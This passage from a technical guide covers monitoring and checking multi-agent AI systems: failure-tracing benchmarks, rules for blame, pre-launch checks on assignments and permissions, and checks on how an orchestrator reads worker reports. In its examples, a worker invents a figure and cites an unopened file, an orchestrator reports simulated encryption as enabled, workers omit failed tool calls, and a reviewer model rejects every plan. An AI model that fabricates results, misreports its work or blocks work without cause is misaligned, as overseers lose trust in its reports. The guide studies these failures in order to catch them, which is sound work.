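From the first row to the last, the paper reports a relative improvement of 22% in finding the responsible agent and 76% in finding the step, and concludes that finding the step depends more on complete information. In percentage points, the gains are nearly equal, at 12 and 13. The second looks larger because it starts from a much lower base. Inputs and metadata are worth keeping either way, but even with the full trace, the agent tracing the failure picked the wrong step in about seven runs out of ten.

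An orchestrator's planning errors may be especially hard to trace. In Magentic-One, automated tracing found the decisive step 8% of the time when it came early in the run, 19% when it came in the middle, and 52% when it came late. The researchers suggest that a late error tends to leave an obvious contradiction nearby, while an early one often becomes visible only when later work fails.

Replaying the run helped a little. The tracing agent proposed up to three suspect steps and described what each one's output should have been. For each suspect, it replayed the run to that step, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected error, and watched the next three steps. For the missing plant, the tracing agent would return to the point where the orchestrator wrote D's assignment, remind the orchestrator of plant 12, and check whether D then reported a figure for it. Accuracy in identifying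 the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more runs out of 220, and accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. Because the replay stops after three steps, it can show that a change improves those steps, but not that the run would have succeeded.

### Other ways to trace a failure

The 184 output-only logs came from an earlier benchmark, Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They cover 127 systems: Magentic-One and 126 teams generated by the Captain-Agent method. Three experts spent 84 hours in all labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

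Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to find the fault. The model either read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent responsible, with 53.5% accuracy, while reading step by step was best for finding the decisive step, with 14.2%. Performance fell as logs grew longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps all three methods almost always missed the decisive step.

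Two later methods, both from 2025, improved on these results. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues applied the software-testing idea that code is suspect if it runs often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. Their method, FAMAS, repeats the failed task 20 times, uses a language model to turn each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and looks for actions that recur in failures. This takes about 105 minutes per failure on average, and about four hours for a complex Magentic-One run.

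Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, kept to a single log but changed how a model reads it. Their method, ECHO, shows each step and its immediate neighbours in full and compresses other steps more heavily the further away they are. Three model analysts then judge the log separately, each with different instructions, such as to be sceptical or to look for patterns. Their votes count in proportion to their stated confidence.

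All of these methods have results on Who&When:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Random guess | 21% | 12% |
| Whole log at once (Zhang and colleagues) | 54% | 9% |
| Step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 32% | 14% |
| Twenty reruns (Ge and colleagues) | 58% | 29% |
| Layered log and vote (Banerjee and colleagues) | 68% | 28% |

The comparison is rough. The figures for the reruns are averages over all the logs, while the others give equal weight to the generated teams and Magentic-One. ECHO also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than GPT-4o, so some of its advantage may come from the model. More seriously, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* could not reproduce the published results for FAMAS and ECHO, so it left both out of its comparison.

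Repeating a task also has limits that the accuracy figures don't show. If a worker fails once because of a rate limit, 20 reruns may not reproduce the error. If the workers send emails or change files, the harness has to block those actions during the reruns, or the workers will repeat them 20 times.

For a supervisor, automated tracing is more useful over many runs than for a single incident. When Zhang and colleagues added up each method's verdicts across Magentic-One's failures, all three methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault, a worker that browses the web. This evidence comes from only 58 failed runs of one system, but it suggests that a method too inaccurate to explain a single failure might still help decide which agent to improve first. An approximate step can also be useful. Banerjee and colleagues came within five steps of the labelled one in 61% of Magentic-One's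 failures, so a person could read that stretch of the log instead of all of it.

### Failures with several causes

These accuracy figures all depend on the assumption that each failure has one decisive step. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a failure often has several steps that could defensibly be called decisive. One analyst may think an agent should have searched the web before writing any code, while another finds it acceptable to start with the code. They will then disagree about where the run went wrong.

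MP-Bench is a benchmark built from 289 logs. Three experts independently judged every step of every log and could mark as many as they liked. For each step they marked, they explained the failure and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%.

In and colleagues keep these disagreements and rank the steps by how many experts marked them, so that a developer can start with the ones all the experts consider faulty. They also get a ranking from models by running one model three times and combining its answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the experts' ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's logs, against 0.13 for a random ranking. Combining one answer from each of three models raised the score to 0.50. The researchers conclude that models had seemed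 bad at tracing failures because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Their score gives credit for a partly correct ranking, while Who&When's step accuracy, on which models did poorly, counts only exact matches. A better result on one therefore doesn't explain a poor result on the other. Disagreement between experts also doesn't prove that every marked step was a cause, since some experts may mark more steps than others, and the three did not review each other's choices. But the annotators of Who&When and TraceElephant had to settle on a single step even when two errors had contributed, so their agreement doesn't show that there was only one cause.

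### Two rules that blame different agents

Suppose worker D opens the files for plants 10 and 11 and finds 100 tonnes in each, but never opens the file for plant 12. It invents a figure of 100 tonnes for plant 12, cites the unopened file as its source and reports a sum of 300. The orchestrator has standing instructions to check every figure against the source file before it updates the ledger, but it skips the check. It adds 300 four times and returns 1,200 tonnes, which is 200 too low.

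| Step | Agent | Action |
| -: | :- | :- |
| 1 | Worker D | Reports 100 tonnes for plant 12 without opening the file |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Marks plants 10–12 as finished without checking the file |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Returns 1,200 tonnes |

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Steps 1 and 2 both qualify, because either worker D or the orchestrator would have found the figure of 300 tonnes for plant 12 by opening the file. Under the rule, the earliest decisive error determines blame, so the failure is attributed to D.

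*Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and treats an error as recoverable as long as a later agent has the duty to catch it. The orchestrator had that duty and neglected it at step 2, so under this rule the failure is attributable to the orchestrator.

The result depends on the orchestrator's duty to check. Under a literal reading of the rule, failure was not inevitable until step 3, because the orchestrator could have gone back to the file at any time before it answered. If its instructions had not included the sentence about checking, the blame would move back to worker D, even if both agents' actions were unchanged. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing the orchestrator's instructions, which is another reason to log them.

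The people who labelled Who&When worked from yet another rule, a written guideline to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake if several had made one. Most people would probably call inventing a figure more serious than failing to check it, but someone who expects more of a checker could disagree. The labels may therefore not always follow the formal definition in the same paper.

A supervisor can trace a failure to both agents by recording in the log the step where the error began and the step where someone should have caught it. This helps identify a repair for each step. The harness could check the tool calls and reject any report that cites a file the worker never opened. It could also leave a row of the ledger marked unfinished until the orchestrator has opened the source file.

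### Why counts of orchestrator failures differ

The choice of rule also affects published estimates of how often orchestrators are at fault, which vary widely. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator and the rest to the workers. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* attributes 18–29% to orchestrators and planners, and more than half to agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise act on the outside world.

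Zhu and colleagues counted orchestrator and worker failures in preparation for a mathematical model of the orchestrator's uncertainty. They built four systems, one each for research reports, coding, web browsing and document retrieval. In each system, GPT-4o directed workers running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. People then labelled each failure as an orchestrator failure (an error of planning or routing) or a worker failure (an error in using a tool). The orchestrator's share ranged from about 64% in web browsing to 79% in document retrieval. The paper doesn't report how many failures were labelled or how well the labellers agreed.

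The rule about missed checks moves blame from a worker to an orchestrator that should have caught the worker's error. This should give TraceElephant the higher share, so something else must outweigh the rule's effect and explain the gap.

The systems differ, but probably not enough to explain the different results. A fifth of TraceElephant's failures come from SWE-Agent, which has no workers. But one of Zhu and colleagues' systems follows the design of Magentic-One, which TraceElephant also includes. Zhu and colleagues attribute at least 64% of that system's failures to its orchestrator, more than twice the highest share that TraceElephant reports for any orchestrator or planner. Who&When also attributes Magentic-One's failures most often to its web browsing worker.

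The tasks overlap only partly. Both groups used GAIA and AssistantBench, but Zhu and colleagues added tests of programming, report writing and answering questions about images, and they don't say which system failed on which test. Many of TraceElephant's tasks depend on live websites, which give a web browsing worker more chances to fail than a programming task does.

The labels probably account for much of the rest. TraceElephant's annotators could blame any agent, including a separate verifier that let an error through. Zhu and colleagues' systems had no verifier, and their labellers had only two categories. Worker D's invented figure is hardly a planning error, but it isn't quite a tool-use error either. Zhu and colleagues also count bad retrieval strategies as orchestrator failures, whereas TraceElephant's annotators might blame the agent that ran the search.

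Zhu and colleagues give another reason for caution about their own figure. An orchestrator often repairs its workers' errors, and this makes its own share of the remaining failures look larger. Suppose that in a large number of runs the workers make 100 errors and the orchestrator makes 20, with never more than one error in a run. The orchestrator repairs 90 of the workers' errors, and every error left unrepaired ruins its run. That leaves 30 failed runs, 10 due to workers and 20 due to the orchestrator:

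20 / (10 + 20) ≈ 67%

The orchestrator gets two thirds of the blame, although the workers made five times as many errors. If it also had a duty to catch the last 10, it would get the blame for all 30 failures under the rule about missed checks. Neither percentage measures how often the orchestrator makes a bad decision, which would require examining its decisions in successful runs as well.

Nobody appears to have labelled the same failures under both schemes, which would show how much of the gap comes from the labels. TraceElephant's 220 traces would be suitable because they record the inputs and instructions that both schemes need. Neither 67.7% nor 18–29% is a safe estimate for another system. A supervisor who wants to know where to focus can label a sample of their own failed runs, if they first write down the rule for assigning blame.

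## Checking how the task is divided and assigned

Errors in dividing a task are hard to trace after a run but easier to find beforehand, because the harness has every assignment in writing before a worker sees it.

An orchestrator can go wrong here in at least six ways, and each needs its own check:

| Fault | Check | When to run it | Cost | If the check fails |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A part left out | Every required part appears in an assignment | Before launch and after every change of plan | A short script, once a list of parts exists | Hold the launch until a worker has the part |
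| A part given twice | No part appears in two assignments, unless the plan marks it as a deliberate repeat | Before launch and after every change of plan | The same script | Withdraw one copy, or count the part only once |
| A dependency ignored | A part that needs another part's result starts later and receives that result | Before launch, and again when the result arrives | A script if the plan lists dependencies, otherwise a model or person has to find them | Delay the part or add the handover |
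| An ambiguous instruction | A reader who sees only the assignment lists what it leaves open | Before launch | About one model call per assignment | Rewrite the assignment |
| An unsuitable worker | The worker has the tools for the part and a good record on similar parts | Before launch, and again if the worker gets stuck | Little for tools, more for keeping records | Use the next worker on a fallback list |
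| Permissions too wide | The worker's permissions match what the part needs | Before launch, with the harness enforcing them during the run | A comparison of two lists, plus the work of writing them | Remove the extra permissions |

### Comparing the required parts with the assignments

Suppose the orchestrator never assigns plant 12 and assigns plant 11 to both C and D. Worker C reports 400 tonnes for its four plants, and worker D reports 200 tonnes for its two. The orchestrator adds up the four reports:

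300 + 300 + 400 + 200 = 1,200

The correct total is 1,400 tonnes. Leaving out plant 12 removes 300 tonnes and counting plant 11 twice adds 100, so the errors partly cancel. Checking each report against its assignment and the emissions files does not reveal either error. Counting the figures doesn't either, because the orchestrator has received twelve figures for twelve plants.

A table of required parts against assignments exposes both errors before any worker starts:

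| Plant | Worker | Times assigned |
| :- | :- | -: |
| 1, 2, 3 | A | 1 each |
| 4, 5, 6 | B | 1 each |
| 7, 8, 9 | C | 1 each |
| 10 | D | 1 |
| 11 | C and D | **2** |
| 12 | None | **0** |

If each assignment lists its plant numbers separately from its text, a script can build this table and flag every plant whose count is not 1. The script has to take the plants from the user's request, because if it took them from the orchestrator's plan, plant 12 would have no row and the table would look complete. The listed numbers also have to match the text, since the worker acts on the text. It is safest to have the harness write the numbers into the text.

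When the check fails, the harness can let A and B start and hold back C and D until the orchestrator has corrected their assignments. Someone could also build the table from the finished reports, but by then the workers have done the duplicate work. If the parts were payments to suppliers, the company would have paid one supplier twice.

The request already lists the twelve plants, but a request such as "find out why sales fell" doesn't list its required parts, so someone has to write them down before the check can run. An orchestrator that writes its own list may leave the same item out of both the list and the assignments, so a person or a separate model should write the list or at least review it.

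### An ambiguous assignment that the table misses

Now suppose each file lists emissions for both 2024 and 2025, and D is told to report "the emissions of plants 10, 11 and 12" without being given a year. Plant 12 emitted 200 tonnes in 2024, while plants 10 and 11 emitted 100 tonnes each in both years. D reads the 2024 figures and reports 400 tonnes, so the total comes to 1,300. Every plant has exactly one worker, and D's report is a reasonable answer to its assignment.

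Adding the year to each row would catch this error, but a table covers only the details that someone thought to list. A broader check is to show the assignment alone to a model or a person and ask what it leaves unspecified. Asking what the assignment means works less well, because a reader may guess the right year without noticing that it was missing.

The fault-injection experiments in *OrchestraBench* suggest that an orchestrator shouldn't count on workers to guess correctly. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of calculations in which each stage used an earlier result. They wrote one of five faults into the prompts and counted the runs that still ended with the right answer. They then presented the same calculations as a loan application that passes through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager. Each figure below is the share of 30 runs that succeeded:

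| Fault | Plain calculations | Loan application |
| :- | -: | -: |
| A tool fails | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| The assignment is ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The context contains wrong information | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Agents' results conflict | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| An agent acts too early | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When a tool failed, the model usually did the calculation by hand. When the assignment was ambiguous, it inferred the intended operation in about a third of the runs (95% confidence interval for the plain calculations: 13% to 47%). It never recovered from the last three faults, which gave no error message.

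Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed much the same pattern on the plain calculations. Opus, the most capable of the three models, recovered from ambiguous assignments in 10% of runs, compared with 20% for Haiku and 33% for Sonnet in a repeat of its test. With 30 runs per model, these differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect a stronger worker to make up for a vague assignment.

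Retrying didn't repair the three hidden faults. They were still in the prompt, so the model repeated the same errors and detection took longer. If a monitor sends D the same assignment without a year, D will probably report 400 tonnes again. A retry makes sense after a rate limit or a broken tool, but the orchestrator has to rewrite an ambiguous assignment before retrying it.

The researchers also put a fault into the first stage of chains of different lengths and counted how many later stages went wrong. Tool faults didn't spread at all. The other four faults, averaged over 120 runs at each length, spread further in longer chains:

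| Stages in the chain | Later stages with a wrong result (average) |
| -: | -: |
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 4.67 |

Much of this growth is built into the test. Each stage depends on earlier results, so an error that nobody corrects ruins the stages after it. The three hidden faults always spread as far as the design allowed, which was five stages in a chain of seven. The result for ambiguous assignments is more informative, because the model sometimes recovered and the error spread to only 3.7 stages on average. The figures also don't apply to workers that run in parallel. In the plant job, no worker uses another's result, so D's error reaches the total but not A, B or C.

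In a further experiment, the researchers gave the model permission to correct errors, together with the true value from the preceding stage, and it recovered from 67% of the non-tool faults. When they kept the permission but withheld the true value, recovery fell to 8%, about the same as without any help. In this test, the model needed something reliable to compare the result with, as a monitor of the plant job needs the user's list.

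In all of these experiments, a single model played every role, so none of them involved an orchestrator writing an assignment or a separate worker misreading one. The loan application contained the same arithmetic as the plain version. The recovery rates show how Claude models handled faults that researchers had written into their prompts, not how often real orchestrators make such errors.

### Dependencies between parts

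A complete table can also fail to show that one part depends on another. Suppose the user wants each plant's share of the company's emissions as well as the total. The orchestrator assigns the shares to a fifth worker, E, and starts all five at once. Every part has one worker, but E can't calculate any shares until the other four have reported and the orchestrator has passed on the total of 1,400 tonnes.

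Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, a proposal for building checks into agents, describe a real run with a subtler fault of this kind. The user asked for the son of the Italian navigator who explored the east coast of a continent for England, and identified the continent only as the one where a man named Ignacio Esparza was born. The first step was to find Esparza's birthplace, and the agent correctly returned Guadalajara in Mexico. The second step was to find a navigator connected with that region, and the agent returned the wrong man. The third step was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" in the previous result, but that result was a person.

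Each result passed the checks on its own step, because it was present, of the expected type and supported by a retrieved text. Comparing what the second step produces (a person) with what the third needs (a region) would have stopped the run. Afoud and Wu propose such a check but had not yet built it. Their program already rejected plans that contained duplicate steps, referred to steps that did not exist or used tools the agent did not have, without calling a model. An orchestrator's harness could run the same checks if the plan states what each part needs and produces.

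*GNNVerifier* (2026) reports that checks on plans have often neglected these links, and proposes scoring the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models leave the links out. Each model was given a list of parts with the dependencies already worked out, and had to assign the parts to workers and state which results to pass between workers. A simulator then scored the plan without running any workers, and gave zero to any plan that left out a part.

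With 100 parts, the average number of missing handovers ranged from almost none to more than twenty:

| Model | Missing handovers per plan |
| :- | -: |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.32 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.00 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 22.70 |

A good result on a medium-sized job did not guarantee one on a larger job. When the number of parts rose from 500 to 1,000, the share of necessary handovers that Claude Opus 4.8 included in its plans fell from 98% to 44%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still included all of them.

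Software can easily repair this fault if it has the dependencies. In the simulation, Gemini's plans for 100 parts scored 0.25 higher for quality than Doubao's on a scale from 0 to 1. When the simulator filled in every missing handover automatically, the gap shrank to 0.04. But in most real jobs the orchestrator has to work out the dependencies itself, and a script can't add a handover for a dependency nobody wrote down.

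Dividing a job more finely creates more handovers that can go wrong. Chen and colleagues report that harnesses that divide tasks more aggressively don't always do better, because the extra instructions can be a poor fit for the work. If one worker in the plant job calculated both the total and the shares, there would be no handover between those two steps to check.

### Choosing a suitable worker

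The harness can check whether a worker can do a part by comparing the tools the part requires with the tools the worker has. If plant 12's file is a scanned image, it can reject any worker without a tool for reading images. It is harder to tell which of several capable workers would do the part best.

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well orchestrators choose which model to delegate to, using 11 models from seven vendors. Each model acted as the orchestrator on a task and could hand parts of it to any of the other ten. The researchers had measured every model's success at seven skills on separate tasks, so they could check whether the orchestrator picked the model with the best record for the skill needed.

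| Information about the workers | Parts handed over | Best-suited worker chosen |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Description from public sources, in the instructions | 227 | 7.5% |
| Measured success rates, in the instructions | 250 | 20.8% |
| Measured success rates, available on request | 122 | 29.5% |

Orchestrators that knew only the names of the ten workers chose the best one about 48 times out of 339 (14%), little better than the 10% expected from random choice. They did best when they could look up measured success rates with a tool, choosing the best worker about 36 times out of 122 (30%). But they also handed over far fewer parts of the task in that case. The share of good choices rose because they made fewer bad ones, even though they also made fewer good ones.

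Better choices of worker did not produce measurably better answers. The researchers note that the models rarely handed anything over, at most about 0.4 parts per task on average, so even perfect choices could have changed few results. Their definition of the best worker also depends on a rough label for the skill each part required. The test is more useful for finding bias than for predicting quality. For example, GPT-5.5 chose models from its own vendor 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though that figure is based on only 52 choices.

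For systems in production, AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a structured catalogue of what each agent can do. Software uses the catalogue to choose a worker and to replace one that is unavailable. The guidance also recommends an ordered list of substitutes for each important worker, noting how much each substitution lowers quality. AWS warns that teams often write these lists but never test them, so they discover the gaps during an incident.

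A catalogue helps only if the software also has correct information about what the part requires. The routing test in *OrchestraBench* illustrates how this can go wrong, although it involved choosing a method rather than a worker. For each of 26 tasks, a program or model had to choose between calling a tool, running code, dividing the task and reasoning about it. The labels attached to the task fitted its description in 16 cases and were missing or misleading in the other 10.

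| Method of choosing | Fitting labels (16 cases) | Missing or misleading labels (10 cases) |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Always the same choice | 25% | 20% |
| Rules based on keywords and labels | 100% | 0% |
| Word comparison with the task description | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Claude answered every case correctly in three separate passes, but a simple word comparison, with no language model, also solved all ten difficult cases. The rules failed because they relied on labels that the researchers had chosen to be misleading, so their 0% score is weak evidence of how often rules fail in practice. The researchers also wrote the correct answers themselves, and ten cases are too few to tell a perfect method from one that is right 80% of the time. The lesson is to choose the worker from the text of the assignment and to treat any labels as hints.

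### How well models divide tasks

*OrchestraBench* includes an arithmetic test of planning with 20 calculations, such as (a + b) × (c − d). Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors, but the test was too easy to show much about how well a model divides a task, because each calculation falls naturally into three steps.

*SwarmBench* sets harder tasks. It tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds. The orchestrators had no tools and could not see some of the task's material, so they had to rely on workers. One kind resembles the plant job, because the orchestrator had to get workers to download about 11 files on average. GPT-5.4 scored 88 out of 100 on these problems, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 79, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 62, and the weakest model, Qwen3-30B, scored 22. No orchestrator scored above 10 on finding the cause of a fault in a computer system from its logs and measurements.

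These scores combine the orchestrator's decisions with the work of the agents it chose, so they don't isolate errors in dividing the task. All ten models also have newer successors. But the spread in scores on a job as simple as fetching a list of files suggests that a table of parts is worth having even for jobs that look easy.

### Permissions

A worker with unnecessary permissions may do its part perfectly. Suppose D can change the emissions files as well as read them. It reads three files, changes none and reports the correct 500 tonnes. Neither the report nor the record of D's tool calls shows a problem, although D could have altered the company's data if it had misunderstood an instruction.

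This check therefore has to compare each worker's permissions with what its part of the task requires, whatever the worker goes on to do. Someone writes down once what each kind of part requires, such as reading the emissions files, and the harness blocks anything more. If the harness gives every worker the orchestrator's tools, as OpenAI's multi-agent mode does, the company has to limit access another way, for example by giving the agents a read-only copy of the files. If a worker later needs more access, the harness can grant it for that part alone and record the reason.

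### Reviewing the plan before workers start

Scripts can check coverage, references and permissions, but a model or a person has to judge whether the planned parts would together answer the user's question. The most direct evidence comes from *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested a setup where one model wrote a plan, another reviewed it and a third carried it out. The reviewer checked whether the plan was complete, whether the third model could carry it out and whether the dependencies between steps were correct. If the reviewer found a specific defect, the planner revised the plan, up to twice.

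On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require many different tools, the result depended on who reviewed whom:

| Planner | Reviewer | Tasks solved |
| :- | :- | -: |
| GLM-5.1 | None | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 75.3% |

GPT-5.4 was a better planner than GLM-5.1. As a reviewer, it raised GLM-5.1's result by 14 percentage points, while GLM-5.1 lowered GPT-5.4's result by 5 when the roles were reversed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a reviewer is worth its cost only if it could have written a better plan. The best combination cost about 4 cents per task, less than having GPT-5.4 write the plans, because reviewing a short plan takes fewer tokens than writing one.

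Their conclusion rests on two planners and one set of tasks, and the smaller differences may be noise. Review also helped in a second test, on questions about financial documents, where it raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%. This is surprising because, in a separate comparison on the same questions, a stronger planner had not helped at all, while a stronger model for carrying out the plan had added 34 points. Reviewing plans may therefore help even when planning isn't a system's main weakness.

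A reviewer can also reject every plan. In Afoud and Wu's pilot study, a small model with 8 billion parameters reviewed five plans it had written itself and rejected them all. It kept objecting that the plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so revising the plans could not satisfy the reviewer. After the rejections, the agent answered the question without a plan.

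This happened to help. In the versions of the agent that had checks, 12 of 15 runs without a plan gave the right answer, against 1 of 12 runs with one. The study used only five questions, with many repeated runs, so it can't establish whether planning was harmful in general, but it illustrates why the number of rejections is a poor measure of a reviewer. Jiang and colleagues avoided constant objections by telling the reviewer to approve a plan unless it could name a concrete defect. Afoud and Wu suggest turning any defect a reviewer keeps finding into a scripted check, which costs nothing to run.

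A reviewer can also test a plan by predicting what would happen if agents followed it. Ren and colleagues used their simulator to find one missing handover in each of 20 plans, added it if that improved the simulated result, and ran the plans with real agents. The average score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. A model gave the scores, and the paper reports no margin of error for the gain. The simulator's general accuracy is also uncertain. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with real results across six models, but this fell to 0.42 without one of them, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini.

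Work on robots points to the same weakness. *Verify2Act* (2026) checks a robot's plan by predicting its results. With a good predictor, every plan the robot carried out was correct. With a poorer one, plans that passed the check succeeded 59% of the time and plans that did not pass succeeded 67%, so passing was little evidence that a plan would work.

Longer plans are harder to review. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes current verification methods as practical for plans of 5 to 30 actions in restricted settings, but not for open-ended tasks of 50 to 500 or more. Chen and colleagues add that plans made before any work on the task often break constraints that are discovered only later. On well-defined data tasks, though, they cite a study in which planning fully at the start and revising as needed was as accurate as planning one step at a time, and used a half to a third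 of the tokens. A complete plan also gives the reviewer something to check before the work starts.

Each revision of the plan needs the same checks as the original. Suppose D reports that it can't open plant 12's file, and the orchestrator reassigns that plant to C. If D's assignment still includes plant 12 and D later opens the file, both workers will report 300 tonnes and the total will come to 1,700. Redoing the table after the reassignment would show two workers for plant 12 in time to withdraw one.

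## Checking how the orchestrator reads worker reports

Even with perfect assignments, the total can be wrong if the orchestrator misreads what the workers send back. Suppose someone has moved plant 7's file and worker C can't find it. C reports: "Plant 7: no 2025 data found. Plant 8: 100 tonnes. Plant 9: 100 tonnes." The orchestrator enters 0 for plant 7 and adds up the four parts:

300 + 300 + 200 + 500 = 1,300

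Plant 7 emitted 100 tonnes, so the total is 100 tonnes too low. C's report was honest and every plant had exactly one worker, so checks on the workers and on the assignments both pass.

Other misreadings can do similar damage, and reading the raw reports exposes some of them better than others:

| Fault | What the workers report | What the orchestrator does | Total (tonnes) | Do the raw reports expose it? |
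| :- | :- | :- | -: | :- |
| "Not found" read as zero | C: no data for plant 7 | Enters 0 | 1,300 | Yes |
| Partial result read as complete | D: 200 tonnes so far, plant 12 still to do | Marks D's whole part as finished | 1,100 | Yes |
| Caveat lost in a summary | D: 300 tonnes for plant 12, provisional | Returns the total without the caveat | 1,400 | Yes |
| Contradiction ignored | D: 300 tonnes for plant 12. A fifth worker: 100 | Uses 100 and never mentions the 300 | 1,200 | Yes, if someone reads both |
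| Correct minority answer discarded | Three workers read plant 12's figure as 100, 100 and 300 | Goes with the majority | 1,200 | They show the disagreement, but not who is right |
| False report believed | D: 100 tonnes for plant 12, without opening the file | Enters 100 | 1,200 | No |

When the caveat disappears, the total is still correct, but the user will think it more certain than it is.

### Comparing each claim with the raw report

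A monitor can find the error about plant 7 by listing the claims the final answer depends on and putting the worker's words beside each one. The monitor needs the raw reports from the log, because the orchestrator's summary already contains the zero.

| Claim behind the answer | Worker's report | Supported? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Plants 1–3 emitted 300 tonnes | A: 100, 100 and 100 | Yes |
| Plants 4–6 emitted 300 tonnes | B: 100, 100 and 100 | Yes |
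| Plant 7 emitted 0 tonnes | C: "no 2025 data found" | **No** |
| Plants 8 and 9 emitted 200 tonnes | C: 100 and 100 | Yes |
| Plants 10–12 emitted 500 tonnes | D: 100, 100 and 300 | Yes |
| The total covers all twelve plants | No worker gives a figure for plant 7 | **No** |

The monitor then holds back the answer. The orchestrator can send another worker to look for the file, or tell the user that eleven plants emitted 1,300 tonnes and that the figure for plant 7 is missing.

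A script can compare figures like these. The worker gives every item a status ("found", "not found" or "not checked") as well as a value, and the harness doesn't add up the figures until every status is "found". A model or a person has to compare claims written in ordinary prose.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) automates the comparison for texts that a model writes in several stages, such as a summary of summaries. It splits the final text into separate claims. For each claim, a model selects relevant sentences from the material that went into the last stage and judges whether they support the claim. It repeats this check one stage further back each time, until it reaches the original sources or the claim has failed a set number of times in a row. The error probably entered at the earliest stage found to support the claim. In the plant run, the ledger supports "plant 7 emitted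 0 tonnes" and C's report doesn't, so the method would point to the ledger entry.

They tested the method with GPT-4o on 734 claims from book summaries and 560 claims from answers about news articles:

| When the method rejects a claim | Text | Unsupported claims caught | Rejected claims that were really unsupported |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| After one failure | Books | 87% | 44% |
| After one failure | News | 90% | 55% |
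| After three failures in a row | Books | 71% | 76% |
| After three failures in a row | News | 56% | 85% |

Rejecting a claim after one failed check catches nearly nine out of ten unsupported claims, but about half of the rejected claims are actually supported. That may be acceptable before a payment but too slow for a routine summary. GPT-4.1 Mini caught only 18% of the unsupported claims about books when it was given all the sources at once, so this simpler method is a poor substitute. Neither set of texts came from an orchestrator with workers, so the error rates are only a rough guide for such a system.

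### Empty and partial results

C's report at least contained the words "no 2025 data found". Sometimes a worker receives a zero that already hides a failure. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four versions of one query to a commercial data service, with filters for seniority and company size:

| Seniority | Company size | Records returned |
| :- | :- | -: |
| "vp" | "51,200" | 28,417 |
| "vice_president" | "51,200" | 0 |
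| "vp" | "51-200" | 160,884 |
| "vp" | No filter | 160,884 |

The service reported success every time. It uses the term "vp", so "vice_president" matched nothing. It ignored the size filter when the range had a hyphen instead of a comma. A worker that reports "no vice presidents found" is being honest, but the orchestrator would be wrong to enter 0.

A worker can test an empty result by running the same kind of query for something it knows is there. If C's search also fails to find plant 8's file, which C has already opened, the search is faulty.

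The worker's own code can also turn an error into a zero. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a model that guessed a column name wrongly, writing "age" instead of "AGE_YRS", in code designed to continue after errors. Such code ran without reporting an error and produced averages of 0.0 or a count of 0 customers.

Partial results are just as easy to miss. In an example from *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent writes about "the records" as if it had them all. If the service also gives the total number of records, the harness can compare it with the number returned.

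*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes failures that come with an error message from those that look like successes but return empty, truncated or corrupted content. This distinction accounted for almost all the variation in how models treated failed results. A harness can therefore help by adding an explicit error message to any result that looks successful but is empty or cut short.

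Workers sometimes leave failures out of their reports. In *Lost in Delegation*, a worker looking for GDP growth could not open a page on the World Bank's website because of the site's rules against robots. The worker didn't mention this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Checking the orchestrator against the report can't reveal a failure that the report omits, so the harness should attach a list of failed tool calls to every report.

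### Lost caveats and ignored evidence

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked for an automated backup. The worker said that it had only simulated the encryption and the copying to the cloud, but the orchestrator reported both features as enabled. Comparing the claim "encryption is enabled" with the worker's report would have exposed the error.

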